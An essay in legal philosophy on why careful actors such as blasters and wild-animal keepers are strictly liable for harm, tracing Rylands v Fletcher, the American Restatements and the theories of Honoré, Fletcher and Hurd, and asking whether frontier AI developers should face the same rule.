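# The moral grounds of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and whether they extend to frontier AI

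## What strict liability is, and which activities the law applies it to

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. Someone hurt in an ordinary accident can usually recover money only by showing that the person who caused it failed to take reasonable care, and must bear any loss that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Strict liability is an exception to this rule and applies to only a few activities. The standard examples are blasting rock and keeping wild animals.

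For example, in a nineteenth-century New York case, the Cohoes Company was digging a canal on its own land, as its charter allowed, and had to blast through rock with gunpowder. Fragments hit a neighbour's house. The neighbour recovered damages without claiming that the company had blasted unskilfully. A later New York judge, quoted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, approved the result because the damage was "the necessary consequence of just what the defendant was doing".

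Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable. If a tiger escapes from a sound, locked and regularly inspected cage and mauls somebody, its keeper must pay. In *Irvine v. Rare Feline Breeding* (1997), a case about a tiger that pulled a visitor's arm through a wire fence, the Court of Appeals of Indiana adopted the rule that a keeper is liable even if he "has exercised the utmost care to confine the animal".

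A careful driver, by contrast, owes nothing. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, by the law professor Kenneth Simons, cites *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), in which a California court refused to impose strict liability on a driver who had taken reasonable care to control his epileptic seizures. The person injured by such a driver bears the loss, even though the driver caused it just as surely as the canal company damaged the house.

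A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and offers them to the public or to other businesses. Legal scholars have asked whether such a company should be strictly liable, like a blaster, or liable only for negligence, like a driver, because its models might seriously harm people who never used them even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### Paying without being to blame

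Both rules belong to tort law. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue the person who committed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts tort suits with criminal prosecutions. The injured party, rather than the state, brings a tort suit. The plaintiff must show that the claim is more probably true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The usual remedy is damages, a payment to the victim based on the victim's loss, rather than prison or a fine payable to the state.

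A person is liable for negligence only if they caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so doing one's best is no defence. In the leading case, a neighbour warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. The farmer tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his ability but still held him liable. A person can therefore be negligent in law without deserving much moral blame, so moral blame cannot be what distinguishes negligence from strict liability.

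An earlier version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), explains the difference more clearly. A defendant can defeat a negligence claim by showing that he acted reasonably, but he can't defeat a strict liability claim that way, however good his reasons were. Another way to express the contrast is by the duty each person has. A driver has a duty not to injure people by driving negligently, and he keeps it as long as he drives with care, even if he injures someone. A blaster has a duty not to injure people by blasting, and he breaks it whenever his blasting injures someone, however careful he was.

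On this description the careful blaster has committed a wrong, which sounds harsh. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, an older treatment of the subject, distinguishes committing a wrong from acting wrongfully. A person commits a wrong by breaching a duty or invading somebody's right, even if innocently or for excellent reasons. Only acting wrongfully, which means acting without justification or excuse, reflects badly on the person. The duty to repair follows from the breach, and a judgment of strict liability does not settle whether the defendant also deserves punishment or reproach.

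Much of the suspicion of strict liability probably comes from criminal law, where the phrase means that the state may punish people who are not blameworthy. Ordinary tort damages are not a punishment. People may insure against having to pay them, and in some places must, whereas nobody would let them insure against a criminal sentence. Punitive damages, which courts award above the victim's loss to punish or deter, are a rare exception. Someone who thinks it unjust to punish the blameless can therefore consistently accept strict liability in tort, but may still want to know why a careful blaster should have to pay for the harm he causes when a careful driver does not.

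### From a flooded mine to the American Restatements

The modern rule comes from an English case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. Five disused mine shafts, filled with soil, lay under the site. When the reservoir was filled, the water broke through the shafts and ran along old passages into the neighbouring mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. The engineer and contractor had not taken reasonable care, but the mill owners did not know about the shafts and were not themselves careless.

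Fletcher's claim fitted none of the usual categories. The law professor Gerald Boston explains in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* that trespass required direct damage, and this flood was indirect, while nuisance required something offensive or continuing. Fletcher lost in the first court and won on appeal. Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He regarded this as settled law, and cited straying cattle, leaking privies and the fumes of alkali works as examples. The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where Lord Cranworth held a landowner responsible for such an escape "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns added a restriction that mattered a good deal later. He confined the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, which English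 judges came to read as an unusual or special one.

English judges have kept the rule narrow. *Strict Liability* (Wagner, 2012) describes how the House of Lords refused in 1947 to extend the rule from land to dangerous activities in general, and in 1994 required that the damage be foreseeable, which brought the rule close to negligence.

American judges were at first hostile to Blackburn's principle. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings, and the New York court held that the mill's operators were not liable without negligence. It distinguished the Cohoes blast because a blaster throws the rock directly, whereas the boiler's owners had done nothing to send it next door. In *Brown v. Collins*, a New Hampshire case, a locomotive frightened a pair of horses, which bolted and broke a stone post. Judge Doe held that their driver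 was not liable because he had been careful, and attacked Blackburn's principle for imposing liability too widely. Under it, he argued, a man who lit a fire in his own hearth with the utmost care would face ruin if a spark from the chimney burned down the neighbourhood.

This is a serious objection to any rule about dangerous things that escape, since nearly everything can escape and do damage. Courts eventually responded by restricting the rule to activities that are both unusually dangerous and unusual. By the 1930s, according to Boston, close to half of American jurisdictions had adopted *Rylands* or a rule derived from it. What counted as unusual could depend on the place. In 1933, a Texas court refused to apply *Rylands* to ponds of salt water from oil wells, partly because ranchers in dry West Texas had to store water on the surface to keep their herds alive.

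Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, made by judges case by case, and Restatements are the main tool lawyers use to describe it as a whole. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Torts on Risk-Utility Balancing* describes the Restatement of Torts as a multi-volume work that distils general principles from tort law and sets them out as model rules. The American Law Institute, a membership organisation of legal scholars and practitioners, sponsors it. The rules bind nobody until a court adopts them, but they carry great weight. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) reports that courts in every American jurisdiction rely on or cite them, and the American Law Institute had counted more than 210,000 judicial citations to its Restatements, on all subjects, by July 2019.

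The first Restatement of Torts, whose provisions on this subject appeared in 1938, spoke of "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning those that carry a risk of serious harm which even the utmost care cannot eliminate and that are not in common use. Older cases use the word, and the Illinois Courts keep it in their jury instructions. The Restatement (Second), of 1977, replaced it with "abnormally dangerous". Section 519 makes anyone who carries on such an activity liable for the harm it does, even if he took the utmost care. Section 520 lists six factors for a judge to weigh in deciding which activities qualify:

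- whether there is "a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their belongings;
- how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is "not a matter of common usage";
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on;
- how far its dangers outweigh "its value to the community".

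No single factor is supposed to be decisive, so a judge could exempt a very dangerous activity from strict liability because the town depended on it, or impose strict liability on a moderately dangerous one because it was next to a school. Maine's highest court adopted sections 519 and 520 for blasting as recently as 2009, overruling an earlier decision that had required victims to prove negligence.

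The Restatement (Third) reduces the six factors to two conditions, and an activity must meet both. Under section 20, as Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces it, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when "all actors" use reasonable care, and it must be "not one of common usage". The definition depends mainly on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. Because "all actors" includes potential victims, an activity does not qualify if they could make it safe by taking ordinary care themselves.

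An activity's value to the community is no longer a factor. The drafters explicitly rejected it, and Simons regards this as one of the most significant changes in the new text. Under the old test, a defendant could argue that society needed the activity too much to impose strict liability on it. Usefulness still bears on whether it was reasonable to carry on the activity at all, but even a defendant who acted reasonably in doing so must pay for the harm if the activity meets both conditions.

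German law reaches some of the same results through statutes that name particular dangers and attach strict liability to each. The practice goes back to a Prussian railway act of 1838, and Wagner's list now includes trains, cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and genetic engineering. German courts refuse to extend the list by analogy. In *RGZ 78, 171* (1912), the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, awarded nothing to a spectator struck by the anchor chain of a Zeppelin, which a storm had torn from its moorings after a forced landing. The crew had taken proper care, and the strict liability statutes covered animals, railways and cars but not airships. Büyüksagis and van Boom (2018), in *Strict Liability in Contemporary European Codification*, observe that lists of this kind treat seemingly similar dangers differently, which is why European scholars have called for a general clause.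 However, a general clause leaves judges to decide what counts as dangerous enough.

### How far the doctrine reaches

Section 20 makes the operator of a qualifying activity strictly liable only for physical harm, which means injury to people and damage to property. If a shop loses a week's trade because customers avoid a noisy blasting site, that loss is not covered.

The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. The Restatement (Second) illustrates this with a bear that escapes, falls asleep on the highway at night and is hit by a carefully driven car. Keeping a bear is dangerous because it may maul or bite someone. The motorist ran into it as he might have run into any large obstacle, so the keeper is liable to him only if the keeper was negligent.

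Strict liability also does not cover victims who seek out the danger for their own benefit. A neighbour injured by an escaped zoo animal has a strict-liability claim, but a visitor who came to see the animals has to prove negligence, as does a landowner who hired a blaster to work on his own land. If a victim behaves foolishly, the Restatement (Third) reduces his damages in proportion to his share of responsibility, while the older rules denied him any damages if he knowingly and unreasonably took the risk. In the Indiana case, the Court of Appeals adopted strict liability for wild animals but left open whether the visitor could recover, because he had been drinking and had put his fingers through the wire to scratch the tiger.

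The greatest practical limit on strict liability is how few activities qualify. Boston reviewed roughly a hundred decisions spanning thirty-five years and found that plaintiffs rarely succeeded. Courts listed the six factors of the Restatement (Second) but relied almost entirely on one of them, whether reasonable care could deal with the risk. They also made that factor easier for defendants by asking whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, rather than whether it could eliminate the high risk. Describing activities broadly helped defendants too. No precaution prevents harm from a tank that is already leaking, but if the activity is defined as storing petroleum underground, using a sound tank is precaution enough. Boston calls the result a "negligence barrier" and, in 1999, judged the doctrine close to extinction. His survey is large but incomplete, and it predates the Restatement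 (Third). But Simons, writing a decade later, did not expect the new test to change the pattern. Courts had declined to apply strict liability to gas pipelines, power lines, underground petrol storage and even the transport of dangerous chemicals, and in some states blasting was the only activity that qualified.

The requirement that an activity be uncommon excludes more than its wording suggests. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on, as with the gas mains and electric wires that reach most homes in a town. The Restatement's reason is that most people are connected to the activity, even though they don't engage in it. Simons objects that this idea of connection is elastic, and that if the real reason is that customers benefit from the gas, the Restatement should have given that as the reason. Shavell (2024), an economist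 of law at Harvard, goes further and calls the whole requirement a serious policy mistake, since it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability, however much harm it does. Both criticisms seem fair to me as far as they go.

### Several reasons and no single theory

Courts and drafters have said more about which activities qualify than about why. The Restatement (Second) mostly redescribed its rules instead of justifying them. Its comment on wild animals, for instance, describes their keeper as having created a danger not normal to the neighbourhood, but does not explain why an abnormal danger calls for strict liability rather than just more care. The Restatement (Third) gives more explanation, but its drafters concede that "there is no single theory for strict liability in tort". Simons, writing in 2009, found six separate rationales in the comments to the 2005 draft, two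 economic and four concerned with fairness.

One economic rationale for strict liability is that it encourages care where negligence is hard to prove. An explosion may destroy the evidence that the blaster used too large a charge, so the victim may be unable to prove negligence, and a blaster who knows this has less reason to be careful. The drafters thought this rationale weak, and Simons agrees, because a court can deal with lost evidence by inferring negligence from the accident or by making the defendant prove that he took care.

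The other concerns the activity level, which is how much of an activity people carry on, not how carefully they do it. A jury can judge whether a blaster used too much powder, but it is badly placed to judge whether he should have blasted half as often, or not at all in that neighbourhood. If he must pay for every injury, he has a reason to consider those questions himself.

Among the fairness rationales, the drafters rely most on nonreciprocal risk, a risk that one party imposes on another who imposes no comparable risk in return. The owner of a tiger imposes such a risk on neighbours who keep no tigers, whereas drivers endanger one another roughly equally. Simons uses the term "nonreciprocal benefit" for the related idea that someone who creates a danger for his own benefit should compensate those who are hurt and did not share in that benefit. He finds the idea plausible but hard to define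 precisely, since blasting helps make buildings cheaper, which benefits nearly everyone.

Simons rejects outright the rationale of exclusive causation, the claim that the blaster should pay because he alone caused the harm. The blast was not the only cause in the strict sense, because the victim's house had to be there for the flying rock to hit it. In the everyday sense the blaster is the sole cause, but so is a driver who has a heart attack and runs down a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks that driver should be strictly liable. The remaining rationale is the community's sense of what is fair. Simons gives it some weight but not the main role, because one still has to ask whether any principle supports the sentiment.

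The six arguments do not include loss spreading, the familiar idea that a business can distribute the cost of accidents among its customers more easily than a victim can absorb it. The drafters refused to rest the rule on this idea, pointing out that the blaster may be a small firm and the householder may be insured.

Simons concludes that the rationales are more coherent than the drafters' disclaimer suggests, and that they justify far more strict liability than the law contains. They would cover driving, for example, because cars impose one-sided risks on pedestrians who never drive. They would also cover a dog's first bite, because the dog benefits its owner and not the stranger it bites, yet in about half of American jurisdictions the stranger must show that the owner had reason to know the dog was dangerous. Part of the explanation is that Restatement drafters start with decided cases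 and look for reasons afterwards. Simons also suspects that judges accept strict liability most easily where it costs little. Few people keep tigers, so making them pay affects almost nobody else, whereas charging carmakers for every injury on the road would raise the price of cars dramatically. If that suspicion is right, the short list of activities partly reflects what courts thought affordable, and whether the rule should reach a new activity depends on which of the reasons behind it are sound.

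## Why a person who took care might still owe repair

Suppose two blasters take the same precautions. One never has an accident. The other hits a flaw in the rock that no survey could have found, and a stone goes through a neighbour's roof. Under strict liability, only the second blaster has to pay, even though he was just as careful as the first.

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* explains why it looks wrong to demand repair from a person who took care. People tend to think that nobody deserves moral judgement for what he could not control. Yet they often judge by results. They condemn a reckless driver who runs a red light far more severely if he kills someone, although that depends on whether anyone happens to be crossing. Nagel calls this moral luck. If people judged the driver only for what he controlled, they would condemn him only for running the light. Nagel says that also judging him for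 the death is like strict liability, which "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position".

Nagel's argument concerns how to judge people, not who should pay for damage. He also doubts that anyone can consistently judge people only for what they control, since their character and circumstances depend on luck too, and he regards the problem as unsolved. Tort law can operate without a solution because, as Steel observes in *Culpability and Compensation*, liability to compensate in English private law depends at most on responsibility for an outcome, not on moral culpability. A defender of strict liability only has to show that a person who harms someone without fault has a reason to repair the harm, and that other people lack this reason.

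Most people recognise some reason to repair damage they cause, even when they took care. Boonzaier (2020), in *Duties in Tort Law and its Theory*, imagines a batsman who accidentally hits a cricket ball through somebody's window. He ought to get the window fixed, and the natural explanation is simply that he broke it. Boonzaier concludes that duties of repair arise whether or not anyone was at fault, and that the law's usual requirement of fault is what needs explaining. That may be right, but windows are cheap, so the example shows little about how heavy a burden such a reason can justify.

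### Regret, repair and blame

Bernard Williams, the British philosopher Nagel was replying to, used the harder example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death than any spectator would, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will rightly try to console him by telling him it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he needed no convincing. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, the regret a person has about an event because he himself caused it.

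Agent-regret, unlike guilt, does not depend on fault. Nagel says that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself with. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the child's death, he would blame himself.

Repair is separate from regret. The driver may want to do something for the family because he cannot bear to have harmed them, or he may feel no special regret and simply think it unfair that they should meet the costs when he could. Williams suggested asking whether the driver would be just as satisfied if an insurance company had paid. Unlike his regret, payment for a funeral can come from someone else. Strict liability concerns only the payment, so it does not matter how bad a blaster feels or whether he should feel bad.

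However, the example does not show that the driver owes the family money, and Williams never claimed that he did.

### Taking the rough with the smooth

In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) tries to explain how people can be responsible for what they bring about without being to blame for it. He calls this outcome responsibility.

Honoré starts from the idea that to act is to intervene in the world without being certain what will follow, so what people do includes things they did not intend. Oedipus meant to kill a man in a quarrel, and in doing so he killed his father. People also take credit for results they did not fully control. A business manager gets credit for a good year even if the market happened to move his way. Honoré thinks people could hardly do without this practice, because their sense of who they are comes largely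 from what they have done. If the results of their actions did not belong to them, they would have no achievements, only bodily movements that happened to turn out well.

Someone who claims the good results of his actions cannot consistently disown the bad ones. Honoré calls this taking the rough with the smooth, and holds that a person who controls a situation from which he may gain or lose is entitled to the gain but must take the risk of the corresponding loss. He draws the principle from the law, including the law of sales, under which a buyer who acquires the right to the income from a property normally also acquires the risk that the property will be destroyed.

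The comparison with sales is imperfect, because a buyer whose barn burns down loses his own property, whereas a blaster damages someone else's. It is not obvious why standing to gain from blasting should make him bear his neighbour's loss. Another of Honoré's examples, an employer's liability for what employees do at work, fits better, because the person who stands to gain pays for other people's losses. But a critic of strict liability may well object to that rule too.

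Honoré must also explain why it is fair to hold people to these terms, since nobody can opt out of acting in an uncertain world. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams 2014) quotes a passage in which Honoré compares the system to a series of forced bets and says that it need not be unfair to people "likely to be winners overall". As for people who can expect to lose, such as those who repeatedly go wrong, Honoré answers in his lecture that nobody can be sure in advance of ending up a loser. He adds that even losers gain some protection, because other people are answerable for harming them, and he thinks most losers would rather be treated as responsible for their acts. The point about protection is a good one. His claim about what habitual losers would prefer is convenient for the winners and more of a guess.

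Adams worries instead that forcing people to make large bets can be unjust even if the odds are fair. Losing credit for a badly run meeting is tolerable, but a single accident can cost more than a person will ever earn. Even if outcome responsibility is fair in ordinary life, it may not be fair to make people pay full damages on that basis.

Honoré says that a blameless person who has done harm must acknowledge it and try to put it right, but he may owe only an apology, not damages. In an example that Adams takes from Honoré's book, a pedestrian darts into the road through his own fault and a driver hits him. The driver must stop, send for an ambulance and help in the meantime, simply because he has hurt the man. His responsibility is smaller than if he had been at fault, and it may not be a legal one.

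Legal liability therefore needs a further ground. In an earlier essay, *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), Honoré held that this ground can be fault or, where liability is strict, the special risk the conduct carried. A careful driver and a careful blaster are both responsible for the injuries they cause, but only the blaster must pay damages, because only his work carries a special risk.

### How much of this is luck

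Liability for negligence depends on luck too. The law professor Gregory Keating makes this reply to Nagel in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (2006), using a story from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, are equally careless when they glance at a shop window advertising a sale. Fortune drives on without incident, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Such lapses are not rare. A 1970 American government study found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., meaning one who had gone five years without an accident, made on average at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

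Under both negligence and strict liability, it is partly luck whether any harm occurs. Nagel's example of the driver with unchecked brakes already illustrates this, but Keating's reply shows that an aversion to luck is therefore no reason to prefer negligence.

Keating also argues that strict liability can soften the effect of luck on individuals, depending on how accidents arise. If people act separately and seldom injure anyone, strict liability only moves a ruinous loss from one unlucky person to another, and Keating prefers negligence because it costs less to run. But most modern accidents arise from large organised activities. A company that makes enough Coke bottles can be sure that some will burst and hurt customers, and can estimate how many, though luck determines which customers are hurt. If the company must pay for every injury, it can insure and add the premium to the price, so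 nobody faces ruin. Keating concludes that in such cases strict liability protects careful people from bad luck, contrary to the view that it exposes them to it.

This is convincing for bottles, where the injuries are numerous and fairly small. It fits less easily with Honoré's theory. Keating reduces the role of luck by giving less weight to who caused a particular injury. He sees no good reason why one careless person should bear a massive loss while others who were just as careless pay nothing. But Honoré's argument depends on the outcome belonging to the person who produced it. The two fit together best when the responsible agent is the organisation itself, and Honoré accepts that businesses can be responsible in his sense.

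### Whether anyone can owe what he could not have avoided

Some critics object that people can owe repair only for harm they had a fair chance to avoid. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a doctoral dissertation about defective products, argues that if the law imposes duties that people cannot reasonably be expected to fulfil, they cannot predict when they will be liable, and the law fails to respect them as beings who make choices. In *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, Perry (1992) finds all the main arguments for duties of repair flawed or incomplete and defends a principle based on fault. He would not even call a person responsible for an outcome unless they could have foreseen it and had a chance to prevent it.

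A blaster who took care could still have avoided the harm by not blasting. He went ahead knowing that blasting sometimes throws rock however careful one is, and that he would have to pay if it did harm. He could also insure against an accident, since he knew one might happen even if he couldn't predict which. This argument for liability has real force only for activities that people know to be unusually dangerous and can give up without giving up ordinary life. It is weak for driving, because a careful driver and the person he hit could both have avoided the accident by staying at home, but ordinary life requires going out.

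A related objection, from the legal theorist Alan Brudner, is that strict liability demands an impossible amount of care. Since any action might injure someone, people would have to look after one another like extreme altruists. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, thinks this misunderstands the duty not to injure, which is a duty to succeed, not a duty to try. It does not require people to take ever more care, because beyond a certain point extra care stops helping and may make an accident more likely, as when a tightrope walker practises all afternoon and is then too tired to stay on the rope.

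Gardner seems right about this, but his point does not answer Perry. Someone who took all the care that would help and still injured another person can ask why he should have had a duty to succeed in avoiding injury.

### Everything causes something

Another objection to outcome responsibility, besides avoidability, is that it applies to too many people. In *Book Review*, a review of Honoré's collected essays, Budyonny (2000) notes that on Honoré's theory intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible, and that people are always intervening, whether by acting or by failing to act. Honoré does set a limit, since he thinks that the consequences of a later intervention don't count as part of the original action. If a blaster's stone makes a hole in a roof and a burglar climbs in through it a week later, the blaster is responsible for the hole but not for the theft. This limit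 narrows what people are responsible for, but under the theory a careful driver is still responsible for running someone over.

The American law professor Richard Epstein accepted a result this broad. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), he argued that a person who causes harm should presumptively pay for it, careful or not. He kept "cause" from meaning almost anything by limiting it to cases where one person hits another, frightens him, forces a third person to hit him, or creates a dangerous condition that injures him. Epstein allowed defences, such as the victim's acceptance of the risk, but strict liability would be the general rule rather than a special rule for activities like blasting. Under that rule, the epileptic driver in *Hammontree* would probably have had to pay.

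But an accident usually happens where two activities meet. Keating says that Perry and the philosopher Arthur Ripstein conclude from this that a general rule of strict liability is impossible. If both parties' activities caused the accident, a rule that whoever caused it must pay does not determine which of them pays unless somebody also asks who was at fault. Epstein's patterns help when a rock hits a house, since the house plainly did not hit the rock, but they help less when a cyclist and a car collide at a crossing, because each hits the other.

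Keating agrees that it takes judgement to assign an accident to one activity rather than another, but denies that the judgement has to be about fault. Under workers' compensation laws, for instance, officials ask whether an injury arose in the course of employment, not whether the employer was careless. Reiff (2015), in *No Such Thing as Accident*, goes further and argues that holding someone causally responsible is already a moral judgement, even if nobody was at fault. If either is right, strict liability is possible, but Epstein cannot derive it from causation alone, because he also needs a view about which risks belong to whom.

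### When a model does something nobody foresaw

Suppose a developer tests a new model thoroughly and releases it. Months later, while helping to run a town's waterworks, the model changes the chemical dosing in a way no test had revealed, and people who have never used the model fall ill.

In some ways Honoré's argument applies better to this company than to a private person. The company meant to release the model, and the illness is one of the results, unless the waterworks or somebody else intervened in a way that makes the harm theirs. If the model had unexpectedly found a cheaper way to purify water, the company would surely have advertised it. It also chose this business in the hope of profit, so it can hardly complain that it was forced to bet. But Honoré's points about identity and self-respect hardly apply to a corporation. The argument therefore rests mostly on the idea that those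 who benefit from good outcomes should also accept bad ones, which did not fully explain why the bad ones should include other people's losses.

The company might answer that it could not avoid what it could not foresee. But "foreseeable" is ambiguous, as Burri points out in discussing when people become liable to defensive force. It may mean that a person was at fault for not foreseeing the harm, which would turn strict liability back into negligence, or only that the harm was conceivable, which would make nearly every harm foreseeable. A meaning between these seems more useful here. Nobody foresaw the change in dosing, but the company may have known that its model would sometimes act in ways the tests had not revealed, and that some of those actions could hurt people. If so, it took a risk it could have avoided. The avoidability objection is much stronger if nobody had any reason to think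 that such a model could do physical harm.

Developers may also complain that strict liability is unfair to those who take precautions, because a company that spends heavily on testing is under the same rule as a rival that spends almost nothing. A company's care is a good reason not to condemn it, but the people who drank the water were careful too, and somebody has to bear the cost of their illness. If the precautions work, the careful company will also have fewer accidents to pay for.

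A careless rival may still be lucky and pay nothing, but the same could happen under negligence. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that a negligent driver who injures nobody is not liable in tort.

The more serious complaint is about how much a careful company might have to pay. Keating answers the problem of bad luck by replacing the threat of ruin with a regular insurance premium, which works best when insurers can calculate the premium from many similar accidents. A model with millions of users may cause a steady number of small injuries, much as bottles do. But insurers have little data for pricing a rare and very large accident, which could ruin a careful company in the way that worries Adams.

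Whether the company knew the rule in advance also matters. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, which is about past greenhouse gas emissions, observes that people who defend holding blameless agents liable usually appeal to a social practice that benefits its participants. Such a practice has to exist before anyone acts on it. A company that knows before releasing a model that it will be strictly liable can insure, charge more or wait, but it can do none of these if it learns this only after the accident.

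None of this settles whether developing AI is more like blasting or more like driving. Vallentyne writes in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* that an agent's being responsible for an outcome leaves open what follows morally. Honoré gives good reasons to think a careful company cannot simply ignore the illness. It owes the victims an acknowledgement, probably an explanation, and some effort to put things right. But a careful driver owes much the same to a person he has run over, and courts do not make him pay damages.

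Justifying full damages for blasting but not for driving requires a second principle that identifies which activities are dangerous in the relevant way. Honoré's phrase "special risk" shows where such a principle would go, but does not explain what makes a risk special. Adams holds that people can become responsible for harm by doing, or being in charge of, something dangerous. His first example is driving a car, so that idea alone does not distinguish blasting from driving.

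## Risks imposed on people who impose none in return

The American law professor George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that a blaster's risk is special because it is one-sided, unlike the risks that careful drivers impose on one another.

Fletcher starts from a principle of equal security, modelled on the philosopher John Rawls's first principle of justice. Everyone has a right to as much safety from other people as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Living in a community involves some background risk, which everyone helps create and has to put up with. Someone injured by a risk above that level has had less than their share of security, and compensation makes up for the shortfall.

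On this view, a defendant must pay if he created a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one "greater in degree and different in order" than any the victim imposed on him, and had no excuse for creating it. The usefulness of his activity doesn't matter. Fletcher's example is a streetcar line whose cars occasionally jump the tracks. Better rails would raise fares, so the community as a whole may be better off accepting a few accidents. Fletcher sees no reason to stop the streetcars, but asks why the few people they hit should bear the losses so that everyone else can pay lower fares.

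### Two drivers and a blasting firm

Suppose Ann and Bill drive on the same roads, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of injuring the other despite driving carefully. If an injury costs $50,000, each faces an expected loss of $10 a year, which is the probability multiplied by the cost. If careful drivers owe nothing, Ann bears that loss herself. If drivers are strictly liable, Bill compensates her for her injuries, but she expects to pay $10 a year for his. Her expected loss is the same under either rule, and so is Bill's.

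Suppose a blasting firm works near 100 houses. However careful the firm is, each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of suffering $50,000 in damage. The expected loss is $50 a year for each household and $5,000 for all of them, and the households impose no similar risk on the firm. Strict liability shifts this loss to the firm, whereas a negligence rule leaves it with the households.

The drivers' risks cancel out only on average. If Bill hits Ann, she has a $50,000 injury and he has none. Fletcher recognises that one might want to spread such losses, but that is a separate reason for liability that does not depend on who endangered whom.

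The same reasoning explains many rules. Fletcher cites a Restatement draft that made the owner of a crashing aeroplane strictly liable to people on the ground, who pose no danger to aircraft, but liable only for negligence to another flyer after a mid-air collision. Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable, but most pet owners are not, because most people have pets, children or friends who pose some danger to the neighbours. Fletcher thinks that the plaintiff in *Rylands*, a mine operator also named Fletcher, would have lost if the reservoir had been in textile country, among other people's mills and dams.

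Negligence also fits the theory. A careless driver creates more risk than other drivers do, so his risk is nonreciprocal among people who drive normally. Strict liability applies the same principle to a different group, comparing the blaster's risk with the risks created by others in the whole neighbourhood.

Fletcher recognizes two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In a New York case, a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, endangering a crowd of pedestrians, and the court excused him. In a Utah case, an irrigation company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated this. It explained the decision in terms of causation, but Fletcher interprets it as accepting an excuse of ignorance. He adds that an excuse removes only the defendant's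 duty to pay. The victim has still had less than an equal share of security, and might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

### Why wait until somebody is hurt?

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's theory fails almost completely. If the injustice lies in taking more than one's share of security, it begins when a neighbour brings home an ocelot, even if the animal never hurts anyone. People should therefore be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". Owners of ocelots and pit bulls would pay into a fund, and their neighbours would draw from it whether or not they had been injured. Hurd also thinks that Fletcher is not entitled to allow excuses. Someone who innocently takes another person's umbrella still has to give it back, and someone who innocently imposes extra risk should be in the same position.

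The blasting example suggests that Hurd's tax is less absurd than she means it to be. The firm could pay each household $50 a year, which they could use to insure their homes. On average, this would cost the firm as much as strict liability. But this works only if somebody knows that $50 is the right figure. If nobody knows, the firm can still pay for the damage it actually causes. Hurd anticipates a defence along these lines and answers that people can recognise reckless driving as dangerous before it hurts anyone. But setting a tax also requires knowing how dangerous the driving is.

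Her deeper objection to paying for risk is that someone who walks under a heavy safe hanging over the pavement, never notices it, and comes to no harm has nothing for tort law to repair. Their life has gone no worse than if the safe had not been there. Fletcher's defenders can concede this and say that one-sidedness matters only once the safe has fallen, when somebody must decide who bears the loss. They then have to add to Fletcher's theory. Honoré's outcome responsibility can explain why the person who caused the harm should do something about it, and the one-sidedness of the risk can explain why they should pay full damages. This combination seems stronger than either theory alone, although it gives up Fletcher's claim to have found a single principle behind all of tort law.

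### Whom to compare, and for how long

Hurd's remaining objection is that nobody can compare the risks people impose on each other. The comparison would have to include every risk each person imposes. A pit bull looks like a one-sided risk to a neighbour who keeps goldfish, but the neighbour may also have a tractor that could roll down the hill, a pond that could flood and a child with a boomerang. Hurd also sees no principled way to sort risks into kinds. An ocelot and a hanging safe could count as the same kind of risk because both can land on someone from above. She even doubts that risks exist apart from what people know. In a deterministic world the safe either will fall or won't, so a probability only expresses somebody's ignorance, and she asks whether the defendant's or the victim's ignorance should count.

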